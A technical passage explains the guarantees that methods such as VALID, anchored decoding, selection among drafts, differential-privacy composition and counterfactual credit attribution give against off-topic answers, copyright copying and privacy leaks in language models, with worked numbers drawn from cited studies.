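Zhang and colleagues used the VALID guide that its developers had released, so the gap between the first two rows likely comes from a different list of unwanted texts. If the guide assigns a high probability to even one listed text, the operator must lower k, which also rejects more permitted answers. Two domain certificates with the same ε are therefore comparable only if they cover the same texts.

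PRISM-BC's bound for each text is valid because VALID's proof works for any score that depends on the answer and not on the prompt. But a guide's probabilities add up to at most 1 over all texts, while a classifier's scores have no such limit, so the total over a set of unwanted texts can be even larger. If the classifier gives a text a low enough score, the system in effect blocks it for every prompt, as a blocklist would. The 72.4% therefore mostly reflects how well the classifier sorts the test texts.

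Harmful answers within the permitted domain are a separate problem. Emde and colleagues describe VALID as a way to keep a model from answering on other topics, not to align it, and they expect their guide to fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. Zhang and colleagues tested this by reversing the correct PubMedQA answers and having a model write convincing false explanations. Given one true and one false answer, VALID's guide ranked them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 84% for the untrained Llama guide and 92% for PRISM-BC.

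A guide that scores only the answer can't catch errors that depend on the question. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about how often tax reports are due, but a bad one to a question about how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training the strong model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, so that the word "shower" would appear in the text the guide scores. Zhang and colleagues leave guides that also use the prompt to future work. Such a guide could distinguish the two cases, but the probability it assigns to an answer would depend on the prompt, so an attacker could also try to raise the right-hand side of the bound.

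## Anchored decoding: a divergence budget spent token by token

Anchored decoding compares two models at every token, and both are given the prompt, whereas VALID compares a finished answer with a guide that isn't. The risky model is strong, but its training data may include copyrighted books. The safe model was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The decoder samples each token from a blend of the two next-token distributions that stays within a set distance of the safe model's. These per-token limits add up to a proven limit for the whole text, but at the usual settings that limit is too large to rule out copying a passage.

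### Two measures of distance

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution Q from a distribution P is

D(Q‖P) = Σₓ Q(x) · ln(Q(x) / P(x)).

For each outcome, the logarithm measures how much more probable Q makes it than P does, and the formula averages these logarithms over outcomes drawn from Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The maximum divergence takes the largest logarithm instead of the average:

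D_max(Q‖P) = maxₓ ln(Q(x) / P(x)).

Suppose a prompt quotes a novel. The safe model gives the novel's next word a probability of 0.01 and one other word 0.99. If the decoder gives each word 0.5, the KL divergence is

0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 1.61 nats,

and the maximum divergence is ln 50, or 3.91 nats. If the decoder gives the novel's word only 0.02, the KL divergence falls to 0.004 nats, while the maximum divergence is still ln 2, or 0.69. Doubling the probability of a rare outcome barely changes the KL divergence, because the outcome is still rare.

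A limit K on the maximum divergence applies directly to events. Every text is at most e^K times as probable under Q as under P, so the same holds for any set of texts E:

Q(E) ≤ e^K · P(E).

A limit on the KL divergence gives a much weaker bound.

### Near access-freeness

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) used such a limit to define copyright protection. In US law, a copyright holder has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it, so two poets who independently write the same poem don't infringe each other's rights.

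For each protected work, the definition therefore compares a model with a safe model trained without access to that work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its output distribution diverges from the safe model's by at most k. Vyas and colleagues allow either divergence and measure k in bits, where one bit is 0.69 nats. If the safe model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long passage, a model within a small maximum divergence of it is also very unlikely to do so.

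Both models get the same prompt. If a user pastes in a passage and asks the model to repeat it, the safe model will probably do so, and the definition then allows the other model to repeat it too. VALID's bound on the passage would be the same whether or not the prompt contained it.

### How the per-token distances add up

The probability of a text is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of a ratio of two such probabilities is a sum:

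ln [Q(t₁ … t_T) / P(t₁ … t_T)] = Σᵢ ln [q(tᵢ | cᵢ) / p(tᵢ | cᵢ)],

where cᵢ is the context before token i. Now average both sides over texts that Q writes. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two distributions over texts. On the right, the average of each logarithm in a given context is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions in that context. Therefore

D(Q‖P) = the average, over texts from Q, of Σᵢ D(q(· | cᵢ) ‖ p(· | cᵢ)).

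By the chain rule for KL divergence, if the divergence is at most k at every step and in every context, the total over T tokens is at most K = kT.

Maximum divergences add up in the same way. If the decoder gives the novel's word a probability of 0.5 at two steps in a row and the safe model gives it 0.01 each time, the pair has probability 0.25 under the decoder and 0.0001 under the safe model. The ratio is 2,500, and its logarithm is 7.82, twice the 3.91 for a single step.

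The contexts in the chain rule come from Q's own sampling. As with masking, the limit holds in all of them because the decoder enforces it at run time. At each step, the decoder computes both next-token distributions for the current context and adjusts the blend before drawing a token.

### Blending the two models

At each step, the decoder has an allowance of kₜ nats. Among all distributions within that distance of the safe model's, it picks the one closest to the risky model's, measuring both distances by KL divergence. *Anchored Decoding* proves that the solution is a weighted geometric mean:

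p*(x) = p_safe(x)^(1 − β) · p_risky(x)^β / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A quick numerical search finds the weight β that uses exactly the allowance. With no allowance, β is 0 and the decoder samples from the safe model. If the risky model is already within the allowance, β is 1 and the decoder uses it unchanged.

Suppose the risky model has memorised the novel and gives its next word a probability of 0.99, while the safe model gives it 0.01. With an allowance of 0.5 nats, the blend gives the word a probability of about 0.22. With 3 nats, it gives 0.77. With 4.5 nats or more, it gives the risky model's full 0.99.

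A fixed allowance at every step wastes budget, because the two models' predictions are similar for most tokens. The decoder instead carries unused budget forward. At step t, the allowance is kt minus everything spent so far. With k = 1, if the first ten steps use 0.2 nats each, the eleventh has an allowance of 11 − 2 = 9 nats. The running total can never exceed kt, so the guarantee for the whole text stays at kT. But 9 nats is more than enough to give the memorised word its full probability of 0.99.

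A second adjustment, the prefix debt, reduces the budget for suspicious prompts. For each prompt token, the decoder computes the log of the ratio of the risky model's probability to the safe model's. It averages the five largest positive values and subtracts the result from the budget before generation starts, which can only tighten the guarantee. With k = 1 and a debt of 6 nats, the allowance is zero for the first six tokens, so the safe model writes them alone. The researchers added the debt because copying in their tests usually started early in the continuation.

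In the tests, both adjustments improved the trade-off between copying and quality. The trade-off was worse when each step had a fixed allowance, when the whole budget was available at the start, and when the debt was removed.

### Copying, quality and speed

The researchers tested six pairs of models on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, with continuations of up to 200 tokens. Six measures of overlap with the real text went into one score: the share of the gap in copying between the risky and the safe model that a method closes. They then compared the methods at settings that closed at least 75% of the gap. These are the best results for Llama 3.1 70B paired with TinyComma, a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters that they trained for the purpose:

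| Method | How it works | Supported claims in biographies | Fluency, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | No risky model | 9% | 3.0 |
| CP-Fuse | Balances the distances to both models | 20% | 3.2 |
| MemFree | Blocks word sequences from listed texts | 37% | 3.2 |
| TokenSwap | Takes the probabilities of common words from the small model | 44% | 3.8 |
| Anchored decoding | Limits the distance from the safe model | 53% | 4.0 |

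For the other five pairs, anchored decoding reached 48–56% and a fluency of 4.2 to 4.5. A language model judged both measures.

In one example, the prompt was the opening of Donna Tartt's novel *The Goldfinch*. The safe model got stuck repeating a sentence about being too afraid of the narrator's mother to go to the movies. With k from 1 to 10, the decoder wrote new and mostly fluent continuations. At k = 15, it continued with the actual text of the novel.

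Running TinyComma alongside the 70-billion-parameter model adds only 2.6% to the arithmetic and makes generation about 1.1 times slower. Models with different vocabularies need a byte-by-byte version, which is 1.5 times slower and takes 3.6 seconds to produce its first byte, mostly because of the prefix debt.

The method also suppresses some legitimate knowledge. A large divergence can occur because the risky model has memorised a passage or because it has learned a fact that the small model hasn't. Accuracy in biographies of little-known people therefore recovered more slowly as the budget grew.

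### What a budget of K nats rules out

The proof limits a distance, but a publisher wants to know how likely a particular passage is to appear. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) connects the two through the passage's surprisal under the safe model, S = −ln p, where p is the probability that the safe model writes the passage. A budget of K nats does not limit the probability of a passage whose surprisal is at most K.

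To see why, imagine a decoder that always writes the passage and then continues as the safe model would. Every text it produces is 1/p times as probable as under the safe model, so its KL divergence and maximum divergence both equal ln(1/p) = S. If K is at least S, this decoder is within budget, so the guarantee can't rule out copying.

Vijayavallabh measured surprisal under TinyComma for 758 protected passages from the 16 novels. The median for 50 tokens was 159.8 nats, or about 3.2 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 1 in 24. With k = 3 and answers of up to 200 tokens, K is 600 nats, nearly four times that median, so the certificate is vacuous for a passage with median surprisal. At this answer length, it becomes vacuous for such a passage once k reaches 0.8.

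When K is below S, the certificate does exclude something. Sort all texts into those that contain the passage and those that don't. Grouping outcomes never increases a KL divergence, so the probability a that the decoder writes the passage must satisfy

a · ln(a / p) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a) / (1 − p)) ≤ K.

For a tiny p, the left side is within 0.69 nats of a · S, so the largest possible a is roughly K/S. If K limits the maximum divergence instead, the bound is e^K · p = e^(K − S). For the median passage and 200-token answers:

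| k | K | Bound from KL divergence | Bound from maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.13 | 2 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.63 | 10⁻²⁶ |
| 1.5 | 300 | 1 (vacuous) | 1 (vacuous) |
| 3 | 600 | 1 (vacuous) | 1 (vacuous) |

The KL bound is weak because it limits only an average. A decoder that wrote the passage 63% of the time and otherwise behaved like the safe model would use about 160 nats on each copy and none on the other answers, for an average of about 100. Anchored decoding couldn't follow this strategy exactly, since banking also caps the running total within each answer, but its stated guarantee covers only the average. Limiting the passage to one answer in a million through KL divergence alone would require a budget of about 0.00015 nats for the entire answer, which would force the decoder to behave almost exactly like the safe model. A limit of 146 nats on the maximum divergence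 would give the same protection.

The certificate weakens as the length limit T increases, because the budget grows with T while the passage's surprisal stays at 159.8. At k = 0.5, the certificate is vacuous with a limit of 320 tokens. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, k would have to be below 0.16 for the certificate to be informative.

The bounds also depend on the passage's position, because the budget accrues gradually. The first 50 tokens can use at most 150 nats at k = 3 and 25 at k = 0.5, so if the passage starts at the first token, the KL bounds are 0.94 and 0.16. A passage later in the answer can also use any budget left unused by earlier steps.

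*Anchored Decoding* includes a version based on maximum divergence, which caps each token's probability at e^(kₜ) times the safe model's. With an allowance of 3 nats, the novel's word can rise from 0.01 to at most 0.20, compared with 0.77 under the KL rule. In the tests, this version had a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy. The researchers prefer the KL version because they consider a worst-case limit too strict, given that courts look at overall similarity. The maximum-divergence version is more useful for keeping the probability of a particular passage small, provided that K stays well below the passage's surprisal.

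### Where copying began

A decoder can reduce copying even when its certificate is vacuous. The researchers describe k = 1.5 as a typical setting among those that closed at least 75% of the copying gap. At 200 tokens, this setting gives K = 300, which proves nothing about the median 50-token passage. The reduction in copying is real, but it was measured only on particular novels and prompts.

To find out where copying starts, Vijayavallabh fine-tuned models to memorise protected passages and paired them with nine safe models. Near-verbatim copying reached 1% of the protected text when k was between 0.88 and 1.17 times the safe model's surprisal per token. At a surprisal of 3.2 nats per token, that would be a k of roughly 2.8 to 3.7. This is plausibly because the decoder must use some of its divergence budget on nearly every token of a memorised passage to follow it, and a k well below the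 passage's surprisal per token doesn't provide enough. For every pair, the certificate was already vacuous at the k where copying began. For a 50-token passage, it became vacuous when k was between 0.08 and 0.17 times the surprisal per token.

The certified budget also exceeds what the decoder uses on ordinary prompts. At k = 3, it used an average of 165 of its 600 nats. At k = 10, it used 171 of 2,000, because it already served the risky model unchanged on 99.99% of steps, so more budget could barely change its output.

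Small budgets give a certificate, but they may preserve little of the risky model's quality. At k = 0.5, with an 8-billion-parameter risky model continuing text at temperature 1, a language-model judge found no improvement over the safe model alone. With the original anchored decoding settings, a temperature of 0.7 and a repetition penalty, the same budget did improve the answers.

### Choosing among complete drafts

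Another way to use a divergence budget is to generate n complete drafts from the safe model and serve one of them. The choice can follow any rule, including one based on a quality score, a majority vote or another model. Vijayavallabh calls this selection and proves that its maximum divergence from the safe model is at most ln n, whatever the length of the text.

The proof is a union bound, like the one for VALID's repeated tries. The system can serve a text y only if at least one draft equals y. Each draft equals y with probability P(y), so

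Q(y) ≤ n · P(y).

The logarithm of the ratio is ln n, which doesn't depend on the length T because the system chooses only once, between finished texts. With n = 64, the budget is 4.16 nats, and the median 50-token passage has a probability of at most 64 · e^(−159.8), or about 10⁻⁶⁸, of appearing at the start of the answer.

A token-by-token decoder with such a small total would be nearly identical to the safe model. By the chain rule, the average number of steps that diverge by more than one nat can't exceed K, which here means about four steps in the whole answer. Selection is subject to the same limit, but its choice depends on how each draft ends, which is information a token-by-token decoder doesn't have. If the system chooses block by block, the budget grows with length again. With 64 candidates for each 10-token block, a 200-token answer has 20 choices and a budget of 83 nats.

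The formula also covers near-copies, but applying it requires an estimate of how often the safe model writes them. If N sampled drafts contain none, the safe model's rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so the rate under selection is below 3n/N. For n = 64, establishing a limit of 1% requires 19,200 drafts for each work and prompt. With a budget of 100 nats, the multiplier would be e¹⁰⁰ instead of n, so no feasible sample could establish the same limit.

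Vijayavallabh tested this adversarially by letting a model that had memorised the passages choose among the drafts. On 100 passages, selection produced no near-verbatim copying with up to 256 drafts, while the memorising model alone reproduced 39% of the protected words on average. This result depends on the safe model not having been trained on the passages. When Vijayavallabh deliberately trained safe models on them, choosing among 64 drafts multiplied their leakage by up to seven, within the proof's limit of 64.

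Selection can't supply knowledge the safe model lacks. On a trivia test, the best of 64 drafts from TinyComma was right 19% of the time. Anchored decoding reached 62%, but only at k = 20. At that setting it gives the risky model's own answers, and the budget for 24 tokens is 480 nats. Selection works better when the safe model sometimes succeeds. On school mathematics problems, a majority vote over 32 drafts from Comma 7B, a larger safe model, raised accuracy from 32% to 55%, compared with 79% for the risky model alone.

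For open-ended answers, whether the judge preferred selection or anchored decoding depended on the setup. When the risky model continued text without its chat format, the judge preferred selection to anchored decoding at both k = 0.5 and k = 10. When the risky model ran in its normal chat format, the judge preferred anchored decoding at k = 10, where its certificate is vacuous. Much of selection's gain came from a scoring model that nobody had checked for protected text. With a scorer trained only on openly licensed text, the gain fell by more than half.

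Generating 64 drafts on a server that runs only the safe model also takes about 22 times as much compute as one anchored answer. A user may still get the answer sooner than with anchored decoding, because the server can generate the drafts in parallel and never runs the large model. With two drafts, which take about a third less compute than an anchored answer, the judge preferred anchored decoding.

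### Several prompts

All these guarantees cover one answer to one prompt, but a user can prompt the model repeatedly. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that near access-free models can still let users copy training text verbatim. In one construction, each prompt in a fixed series recovers k bits of the training data.

For example, suppose the safe model answers a prompt with ten random binary digits, so each possible answer has probability 2⁻¹⁰. A model that always answers with the correct ten digits of an encoded book makes that answer 2¹⁰ times as probable as the safe model does. The maximum divergence is therefore 10 bits, and the model is 10-near access-free on this prompt. Extracting a passage encoded in 1,000 bits would take 100 such prompts, with each answer revealing only ten bits.

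A single prompt can also be enough to extract a training text. The main algorithm of Vyas and colleagues can use any training method, and Cohen constructs one that makes the algorithm's final model return a training text verbatim when the prompt states only the text's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. This assumes that the ideas identify only that text. Both examples are worst cases, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings.

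When the safe model stays the same, the budgets for successive answers add up. Over m answers, selection has a total budget of m · ln n nats, even if the user chooses each prompt after reading the earlier answers. The total for anchored decoding is mkT nats. For the median 50-token passage, selection with n = 64 drafts stays below 159.8 nats for 38 answers, while anchored decoding with k = 0.5 and T = 200 tokens stays below it for only one.

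These totals matter when a user assembles a passage from several answers. If the whole passage must appear at the start of a single answer, the union bound is much stronger, and for selection the probability stays below 10⁻⁶⁰ after 10,000 answers. Assembling a passage piece by piece would require a scorer that chooses drafts that reveal the next piece. An operator who can't rule this out has to apply the cap of 38 answers jointly to everyone who might pool results, which for a public service means all its users.

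Vijayavallabh tried a simple version of this attack, in which the scorer extended a memorised passage by one token per query. After 50 queries it had reconstructed none of 100 passages, although the combined certificate was vacuous for 88 of them. The safe model's 64 drafts included the right next token on only 12% of queries, so the scorer usually could not select it.

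## Privacy and credit: one per-token guarantee that composes and one that does not

Anchored decoding limits how far a text's distribution can move from a safe model's. A similar limit can protect a single document. Suppose an assistant answers questions using a company's internal files, and one file lists Ann's extension. The operator may want the assistant to answer almost as if that file didn't exist, or may let it use the file as long as it gives credit. Both properties have exact definitions, and a developer can impose either one on every token. The privacy property extends to whole texts, though it weakens by a known amount as the text gets longer. The credit property can fail completely after two tokens.

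### Differential privacy

A randomised procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two sets of documents D and D′ that differ in one document, and any set of outputs E,

P(E | D) ≤ e^ε · P(E | D′) + δ.

Here ε limits a ratio of probabilities, not a probability. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, adding or removing one document changes the probability of any output by at most about 1% of its value. The δ allows for rare failures. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) suggests keeping δ at or below about one in a million.

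Suppose the choice of each token meets this condition with δ = 0 in every context. As with the divergence budgets of anchored decoding, the log of the ratio between a text's probabilities under D and D′ is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Each term is at most ε, so the sum over T tokens is at most Tε. This holds even though later tokens depend on earlier ones, because the two probabilities in each token's ratio condition on the same earlier outputs, as Smith (2025) points out in *Lecture 10*. If Ann's file makes the assistant more likely to begin with "dial", the first term accounts for that, and the second term compares the next token's probabilities under D and D′ given that the text began with "dial" in both cases.

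### Why the total can grow more slowly than the length

Steinke shows that Tε is the best possible limit when δ = 0. But a text reaches that limit only if every token contributes a log ratio of the full ε in the same direction. Suppose the assistant chooses between two equally suitable words at each step, and including Ann's file raises the probability of one of them from 0.4975 to 0.5025. Each log ratio is then either +0.01 or −0.01, and most of them cancel. Over 1,000 tokens the sum averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. It reaches the limit of 10 only if the assistant picks the word made more likely by the file every time, which has probability 10⁻²⁹⁹.

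The advanced composition theorem ignores such rare texts. If each token is ε-private, the whole text is (ε′, δ′)-private for any δ′ above zero, with

ε′ = ε · √(2T · ln(1/δ′)) + Tε · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

For small ε the first term dominates until the text gets very long, so the total grows roughly with the square root of T. The table uses ε = 0.01 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶. It also assumes that, without Ann's file, the assistant would write "4417" by chance in one answer in 10,000.

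| Length T | Total by simple addition | Limit on the leak | Total by advanced composition | Limit on the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.027% | 0.53 | 0.017% |
| 1,000 | 10 | over 100% (vacuous) | 1.71 | 0.056% |

The formula helps much only when the text is long and ε is small. For these settings, simple addition gives the lower total up to about 28 tokens. With ε = 1 and 100 tokens, simple addition gives 100 and the formula gives 98.8. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives the exact limit, which no analysis based only on the per-step guarantees can improve.

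All these limits apply to the influence of a single document. If a second file also lists Ann's extension, the assistant could leak the number just as easily without the first file, so the leak would not violate the guarantee.

### Writing from private references

Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, apply this to synthetic documents, such as invented hospital notes that resemble real ones. For each new note, their system takes B real notes and runs the model B + 1 times per token, once with each real note in the prompt and once with none. It then does the following:

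1. It computes how much each real note changes each token's logit, and clips that change to between −C and C.
2. It averages the B clipped changes and adds the average to the logit from the run without notes.
3. It samples the next token at temperature τ from a shortlist that it draws up without looking at the real notes.

Removing one real note can change a logit by at most C/B. Vinod and colleagues add up the privacy loss in a variant of differential privacy with simpler accounting, where the total for T tokens is TC²/(2B²τ²). Under the standard conversion back to ε and δ, a total of ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶ over 500 tokens allows a loss of about 0.15 per token. Simply adding the per-token losses would give a total ε of 74 for the same text.

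A larger batch of notes allows a higher C within the same budget. At temperature 1.1, C is about 0.57 with 7 notes and 2.5 with 31. The higher C lets the system follow the real notes more closely, but the larger batch requires more forward passes.

Vinod and colleagues had TinyLLaMA, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, write 1,000 hospital discharge summaries. They scored the summaries with MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of real ones:

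| Real notes per summary | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 7 | 66.9% | 72.0% |
| 31 | 69.2% | 75.0% |

At ε = 1, the real notes made almost no difference to quality. At ε = 10 they helped, but the formal protection is weak, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000. An earlier method needed 127 notes per summary to reach 70.1% at ε = 10, and couldn't produce any text at ε = 1. MAUVE scores also call for caution, because *ACTG-ARL* (2025) reports that the models commonly used to compute them process at most the first 256 tokens of a text, and that weaker models inflate the score.

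Each real note contributes to only one of the 1,000 summaries, so the privacy loss doesn't add up across them. Using each note only once also limits how much text a small collection can produce. With 127 references per text, 1,013 court cases are enough for about eight texts. *SynBench* (2025) calls methods of this type impractical for large-scale synthesis because the privacy loss grows with every token.

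Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, reduce the privacy loss by grouping similar references, which tend to agree on the next token. Their guarantee depends on how much the references agree, so the operator learns the privacy level only after the system has written the text.

### Paying only for some tokens

Most words in an answer don't depend on private documents. In *Only Pay What You Must Spend*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore let a public model generate every token it predicts with high confidence, which adds no privacy loss. Their system, SparsePay-RAG, uses the private documents only for the remaining tokens. Those tokens stay in the context, but the system has already counted their privacy loss.

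The total then depends on the number of private tokens instead of the full length T. Sun and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 per private token for a total of ε = 1, and 0.5 per private token for a total of ε = 10. If the budgets simply add up, these totals allow only 10 and 20 private tokens, respectively. The system also sorts the documents into topics and uses each topic for at most five questions.

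SparsePay-RAG was tested on 100 trivia-style questions, with Wikipedia standing in for the private documents. OPT-1.3B, a small model, answered 31% correctly without documents and 60% with unprotected access to them. With SparsePay-RAG, it answered 40% correctly at ε = 1 and 51% at ε = 10. An older method, which uses some of the privacy budget on every token, exhausted the budget before it could answer at either setting. The documents helped Llama-3.1-8B less, raising its score from 79% to 85% with unprotected access. With SparsePay-RAG at ε = 1, it scored 83%, which is only four more correct answers out of 100 than without documents.

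### Private, but still copied

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) uses a different measure of privacy. It limits the mutual information between the text and the training data, which is how much the text reveals on average about which records the system used. If each token reveals at most b nats, T tokens reveal at most bT nats, even though each token becomes part of the next context.

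The system divides the private records into 128 overlapping subsets, with each record in exactly half of them, and fine-tunes a version of GPT-2 small on each subset. One subset, chosen at random and kept secret, counts as the real one. The versions vote on each token, and the system adds noise only where they disagree. With b = 2⁻³², an attacker who has seen a million tokens can correctly tell whether a record is in the real subset at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The system still keeps 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning. This guarantee is an average over the random choice of subset, whereas differential privacy covers the worst case.

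Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also planted a test string and forced some of the versions to memorise it. At one setting, the system wrote the string at essentially the same rate whether or not the real version had memorised it, and an attacker gained no measurable advantage in telling the two cases apart. The output hid which records the real subset contained but still disclosed the string. An operator who wants to keep a phone number out of every answer therefore also needs to limit the probability of generating that number.

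### Credit instead of secrecy

Differential privacy prevents a system from relying heavily on any one document, but a research assistant often should rely on one, provided it names the source. In *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, Cohen and Zhang (2026) study counterfactual credit attribution, a property that Livni and colleagues introduced in 2024 to allow such reliance when the source is credited.

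The system returns an answer and a list of credited documents. For any given document, the distribution of answers that don't credit it must be close to the distribution of answers the system would give if it had never had that document. "Close" means the (ε, δ) condition from differential privacy, applied in both directions. A document that the system always credits passes automatically.

The property is ordinary differential privacy if the system never credits anything. A system that always credits everything also satisfies it, but the credits are useless. The strictest version, with ε = δ = 0, requires the two distributions to be identical.

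A developer might impose the property on every token and credit a document in the final answer if any token credited it. Cohen and Zhang show that this can fail, using a predictor with one document, two tokens *a* and *b*, and answers of two tokens. With a probability of 0.01 for a first *a*, it works as follows:

| Context | With the document | Without the document |
|---|---|---|
| Start | *a* 0.01, *b* 0.99, no credit | *a* 0.01, *b* 0.99 |
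| After *a* | *a* with credit 0.5, *b* without credit 0.5 | *b* 1 |
| After *b* | *a* with credit 1 | *a* 1 |

Every row meets the strictest version. At the start, the document makes no difference. After *a*, the only uncredited choice is *b*, which is also what the predictor would write without the document. After *b*, the predictor always gives credit, so there is no uncredited choice to check.

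The complete answers have these probabilities:

| Answer | With the document | Without the document |
|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 0.005, credited | 0 |
| *ab* | 0.005, not credited | 0.01 |
| *ba* | 0.99, credited | 0.99 |

Only *ab* doesn't credit the document, so it has probability 1 among uncredited answers, compared with 0.01 without the document. With δ = 0, allowing this difference would require an ε of at least ln 100, about 4.6. The answer *ba* has probability 0 among uncredited answers and 0.99 without the document. No multiple of 0 reaches 0.99, so the property fails for every ε unless δ is at least 0.99. The required δ approaches 1 as a first *a* becomes rarer.

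### The step that fails

The privacy proof compares each token's probability with and without the document, in the same context, and multiplies the ratios. For credit, the per-token guarantee covers tokens that give no credit at their own step, while the guarantee for the whole answer covers texts that give no credit at any step, including later ones. In the example, the first token never gives credit and doesn't depend on the document. But if the finished answer gave no credit, the first token must have been *a*, since every answer that begins with *b* gives credit at the second step. Masking differs from conditioning on a whole text for the same reason.

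The difference appears as an extra factor when the per-token probabilities are multiplied:

P(text | no credit anywhere) = Πᵢ p(tᵢ | cᵢ, no credit at step i) × F,

F = Πᵢ P(no credit at step i | cᵢ) / P(no credit anywhere).

The per-token guarantee controls the first product but not F. For *ab*, F is (1 × 0.5) / 0.005 = 100. Cohen and Zhang prove that, when δ = 0, the ε for whole answers is at least ln F − Tε for every uncredited text, where the ε in Tε is the per-token value. This lower bound rises as the per-token ε falls, although they caution that changing the per-token ε can also change F.

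For answers of a fixed length, F is 1 if the chance of giving credit at each step is the same in every context, so the guarantee adds up to Tε as before. But such a system would decide whether to give credit without regard to what it had written. Cohen and Zhang leave open whether a more useful condition on the predictor would be enough.

### Adding credit afterwards

Their alternative is retrofitting, in which a wrapper leaves the model's text unchanged and decides which documents to credit. The wrapper must satisfy the property for whole answers while giving as little credit as possible. For δ = 0, Cohen and Zhang prove that the number of model queries the wrapper needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the length of the answer, even if its probability of giving credit can be off by just under one half.

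The proof uses a model that writes random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, except that the final bit is more likely to be 1 if the document is present and the first ℓ bits match a secret string. A wrapper that gives the right amount of credit would reveal the secret string after a modest number of queries, but finding the string from the model alone takes about 2^ℓ queries. For 100 bits, the proved minimum is on the order of 10²⁷ queries, ignoring constants.

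This example also casts doubt on the definition. Let ε = 0, and suppose that after the secret string the document lowers the probability of a final 0 from 1/2 to 1/4. The secret string followed by 0 is then half as likely with the document as without it. But the definition requires this answer to be as likely among uncredited answers as it would be without the document. That is possible only if the system credits the document in at least half of its answers, even though with a 100-bit secret string the document changes the probability of any event by less than 10⁻³⁰.

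For this reason, Cohen and Zhang question whether the property is the right definition of credit. In this example, a δ of 10⁻³⁰ would remove the need for any credit. It is an open question whether a small δ would also make retrofitting practical for other models.
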